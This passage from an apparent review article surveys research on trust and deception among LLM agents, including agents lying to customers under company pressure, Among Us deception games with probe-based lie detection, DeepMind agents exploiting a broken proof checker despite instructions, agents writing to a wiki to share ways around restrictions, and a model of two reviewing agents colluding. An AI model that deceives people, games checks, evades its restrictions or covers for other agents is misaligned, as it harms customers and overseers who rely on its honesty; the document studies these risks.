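| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 84.4% | 68% | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 83.6% | 75% | 3.39 | 2.68 |
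| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 83.4% | 82% | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.91 | 74.5% | 78% | 3.44 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 74.0% | 83% | 3.79 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 43.8% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Flash's agents rarely died from misplaced trust. Wrong passwords killed less than 1 per cent of them, compared with about 5 per cent of GPT-5.1's agents. But Flash's agents submitted passwords only half as often as GPT-5.1's, and more than half of them died, nearly always because no agent had acted.

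Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is right where delay is dangerous, but delay was dangerous here because Chen's rules made it so. If waiting had carried no penalty and a wrong password had killed the whole team, Flash might have done much better. A high score also didn't require trust. GPT-5.4-mini changed its checking only a little, but it had checked so rarely from the start that it outscored both Claude models when D was reliable.

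Each model had only five runs with a reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures, so the scores are noisy. Flash's scores, for example, were higher when D failed once (1.17) than when D never failed (0.86).

The main limitation in applying this to competing agents is that D makes mistakes but doesn't deliberately deceive. Its wrong answers also tend to be discovered quickly, because the agent that relies on them dies. At GPT-5.1's rate of 0.06 checks per game, a rival whose lies weren't exposed this way could expect to play about 17 games before anyone checked its work.

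### A trusting customer and a dishonest agent

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives one side a motive to lie by having 18 language models play customer-service agents for companies that would rather not pay what they owe. In one example, a customer is entitled to a refund on her card, but the retailer's agent gets a private note with instructions to keep the money in-house by any means available. The note doesn't mention lying. Before each conversation, with no customer present, the researchers asked the model what the customer was owed. They scored only the cases it got right.

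On average, the models lied in about a quarter of these cases. Without the note, none of the models with reported figures lied in more than 2.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time. Some of these lies were about things the researchers had not tested beforehand, such as invented fees. Among the 15 models with complete records, the rate drops from 22 to 15 per cent if we count only conversations in which the agent never mentioned what it owed.

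The customer was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which could look up the company's policy. The researchers set its initial trust at 0.20, 0.50 or 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. This made almost no difference to how often agents lied, and the rate stayed near 38 per cent among the 11 models that lied most. Customers with low trust detected 72 per cent of the lies, while those with high trust detected only 32 per cent. The share of lies that succeeded was 18 per cent with low trust and 58 per cent with high trust. As a share of all cases, including those without a lie, agents successfully deceived high-trust customers roughly 22 per cent of the time and low-trust customers 7 per cent.

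Lies worked on trusting customers, which is unsurprising because the researchers had instructed these customers to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. They also set formulas for how trust changes. A detected lie lowers trust t by 0.10 + 0.45t, which takes a customer from 0.85 to 0.37. If the agent then openly offers what it owes in every round, trust rises by 0.24 × t × (1 − t) per round and takes ten rounds to return to 0.85. So the study doesn't show how a language model comes to trust or mistrust.

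The evidence is more informative about the agents that lied. A calculating agent would lie mainly to customers who believed it, but these agents did not. They may not have noticed the opportunity, since they could judge a customer's trust only from its messages.

The researchers also tried to train one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to serve the company better. Fifty steps of RL that rewarded the company's preferred outcome moved the model's lying rate from 51 to 53 per cent, a difference well within chance. Fine-tuning on conversations in which the customer got what she was owed lowered the rate to 40 per cent. The RL was too brief to rule out that reward could teach such a model to lie more. But the model already lied in about half of the cases before the RL, whereas Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent learned to lie from reward.

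### What small talk can do

Buyl and colleagues tested what would raise the trustor's trust, rather than scripting it. The trustor and trustee were copies of the same model, either GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3, all older than the models in Chen's study. In one condition, the two first exchanged three rounds of small talk. In others, the trustor received a prewritten friendly conversation or an instruction describing an existing relationship with the trustee. None of these conditions gave the trustor evidence that the trustee was reliable.

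The researchers then measured trust in three ways. They gave the trustor an 18-question psychological test designed for people in close relationships. They asked how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 it would invest in variants of the trust game. Finally, they had the trustee argue against the trustor's usual answer to contentious questions and recorded whether the answer changed. The wording of the argument was identical in every condition.

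Small talk made the trustors 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to change their answers to yes-or-no questions and 5 to 10 points more likely to change their judgements of politicians. It also raised their stated trust in the trustee by 7 to 15 points. Its effect on investments of $100,000 depended on the style of the conversation, ranging from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 6. DeepSeek invested markedly less at high stakes.

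Across the 24 versions of these treatments, the correlation between professed faith and investment at $1,000 was −0.54, so treatments that made a trustor express more faith tended to make it invest less. Correlations between the questionnaire and persuasion ranged from −0.34 to 0.13. These results are good evidence that asking a model about its trust can't replace observing what it does, in line with Chen's requirement that a measure record costly behaviour. The negative sign is less certain, because a model whose usual answer is already the most trusting one can't score any higher, and each data point is an average over only three models.

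Being persuaded is also a doubtful measure of trust, because the trustor risked nothing by changing its answer. Buyl and colleagues suspect that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, distorts the questionnaire. It could also affect persuasion. But a rival could exploit an easily persuaded agent whatever the cause. A dishonest agent can make small talk as easily as an honest one, so by Bayes' rule a conversation about hobbies should not make an agent's claims more believable.

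The trustors showed little sign of believing another agent just because it was also an AI. When their instructions identified the partner only as an AI, they changed their answers about 1 point more often. At the lowest stakes, however, they invested 12.5 points more. Buyl and colleagues' conclusion that trust depends on a specific relationship therefore fits the persuasion results better than the investment results.

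### Better at deceiving than at detecting?

Agents can lie and look for liars at the same time in Among Us, a video game that several research groups have adapted into a text game. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and a few are impostors who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body, the players discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

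Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had 18 language models play both roles and rated each model separately for deceiving and for detecting deception. They used the Elo system from chess, in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. Models trained with RL were "comparatively much better at producing deception than detecting it".

This doesn't establish that RL caused the imbalance. *Among Us* elsewhere attributes the same pattern to frontier models, which differ from older ones in size and data as well as in RL. A controlled comparison would need the same model before and after RL.

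*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers only crewmates, the players who must find the impostor. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a version with 7 billion both won less than 20 per cent of games. RL made the smaller model significantly better than the larger one. Training models to predict who the impostor was improved their listening and, indirectly, their speaking. RL can therefore help the side that has to find the liar, if finding the liar is rewarded. If general-purpose models are better at lying than at catching liars, that may mean their training seldom rewards them for catching anyone. The trained crewmates sometimes lied as well, even though their side wins by exposing liars.

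For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games, each with 4 to 8 players based on Llama 3.2, and used another model, Gemini, to classify what the players said. Of the statements Gemini classed as deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and only 2.2 per cent were outright falsehoods. None of the types of deception predicted who won. Crews won more often when they ejected more players, but how much they talked made little difference.

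The share of equivocation probably overstates how much these agents deceived. Milkowski and Weninger compare the rates for impostors and crewmates, so the classifier also found equivocation among crewmates, who had no reason to hide their role. A crewmate who says it was near the storage room but didn't see much may be telling the truth. Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections and interpret it as a response to social pressure. But each ejection requires a meeting, in which every surviving player speaks up to three times, so games with more ejections would contain more vague statements even without social pressure.

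Text-only games also leave out many of the ways agents can mislead each other. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves the game into a three-dimensional world, where agents can deceive through actions as well as words. It cites an earlier finding by O'Gara that stronger models deceived better mainly because they argued more persuasively, while their other actions changed less.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also found a way to detect lies without relying on the other players. They trained probes on the internal activity of models that had been told to act dishonestly, then tested the probes on statements from the game. The probes scored a deceptive statement higher than an honest one more than 95 per cent of the time. A competitor is unlikely to give others access to its network, but an operator that runs both agents could use the probes.

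### Agents that saw their rivals cheat

The researchers in the experiments so far set out to study trust or deception. According to tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026. They wanted instead to see how a large group of agents collaborates, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

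Clark's *Import AI 472* describes how 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Once an agent had solved a problem, that problem was no longer available to the others.

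After 57 minutes the agents had solved 37 problems. Then one of them found that it could get a false proof past the automatic checker by redefining the notation. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. The DeepMind researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the trick despite the instructions |
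| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused, and reported or protested against it |
| Unaware | 62 | Never learned of it |

The Next Web's headline figure of 14 per cent is a share of all the agents, including those that did not know about the trick. Of the 38 that did know, 14 used it, or 37 per cent.

The five converts matter most for a study of trust, because they cheated only after seeing others gain from it. Some had worked on genuine proofs and lost the problems to cheats that had put in far less effort. A selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have cheated at once. The converts behaved more like hunters in the Stag Hunt who give up on the stag when they see their partners chasing hares.

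But when the false proofs appeared in the library, some agents also concluded that the threat of detection had been a bluff. They may have cheated because they had stopped relying on their rivals' restraint, or because they no longer expected a penalty. A single run without a control group can't show which explanation is right. One could repeat the run with a group of agents that finds out the checker is broken but never sees anyone exploit it.

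The whistleblowers sent bug reports, warned their peers and proposed repairs, and one announced a boycott. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was reading the reports and the agents couldn't remove a false proof or penalise its author. Like a trustor that can't withdraw, they could detect a breach but not respond effectively.

### Is more trust desirable?

The case for more trust rests mainly on Chen's results. An agent that can't stop checking wastes resources and may fail to act in time. Chen warns that companies that use smaller models to save money could end up with stalled decisions. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team describes a related weakness in agents, which work well with others they can treat as tools with defined inputs and outputs but stumble when they have to treat them as lasting peers with their own goals.

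In Buyl and colleagues' results, by contrast, trustors became easier to persuade without learning anything about the trustee's reliability. Chen's answer to this kind of problem is calibration, which means trusting an agent as far as its record justifies. This would protect an agent from many unreliable partners, but not from one that acts reliably until it can gain from betrayal.

Calibration does not prevent collusion, in which two agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Suppose a company has two agents review each other's work. If both take shortcuts and neither reports the other, each gains 1 unit per round. Reporting the other earns a one-time reward of R but ends the arrangement. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying silent is worth 10 units and reporting is worth 1 + R. The company must set R above 9, or the agents will cover for each other. Each would be right to trust the other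 to stay silent, because the long-term interest that makes a trustee honest in the trust game makes collusion worthwhile here.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025) lists collusion as one of the group behaviours that researchers can't explain by looking at individual agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more generally that a group may not share the safety properties of its members.

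Real incidents show agents working together to break rules, but they are weaker evidence that trust made this possible. Clark describes one from June 2026, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write to an obscure German wiki and left about 18,000 posts there, pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions. They seem to have run little risk from one another, since the available account mentions no rivalry between them and nothing that one could gain by giving another a wrong answer. The DeepMind agents that cheated didn't need to trust each other either, because the trick worked for each agent on its own.

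Chen's measure would have difficulty detecting collusion that does depend on trust. An agent that stops checking a partner because the partner's work is good gets the same score as one that stops because the two are colluding. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by having the partner start making errors that benefit both agents and harm a third party. If the agent resumes its checks and reports what it finds, its earlier trust was based on the quality of the partner's work. If it notices the errors and doesn't report them, its trust is a greater risk to the operator than mistrust would be.
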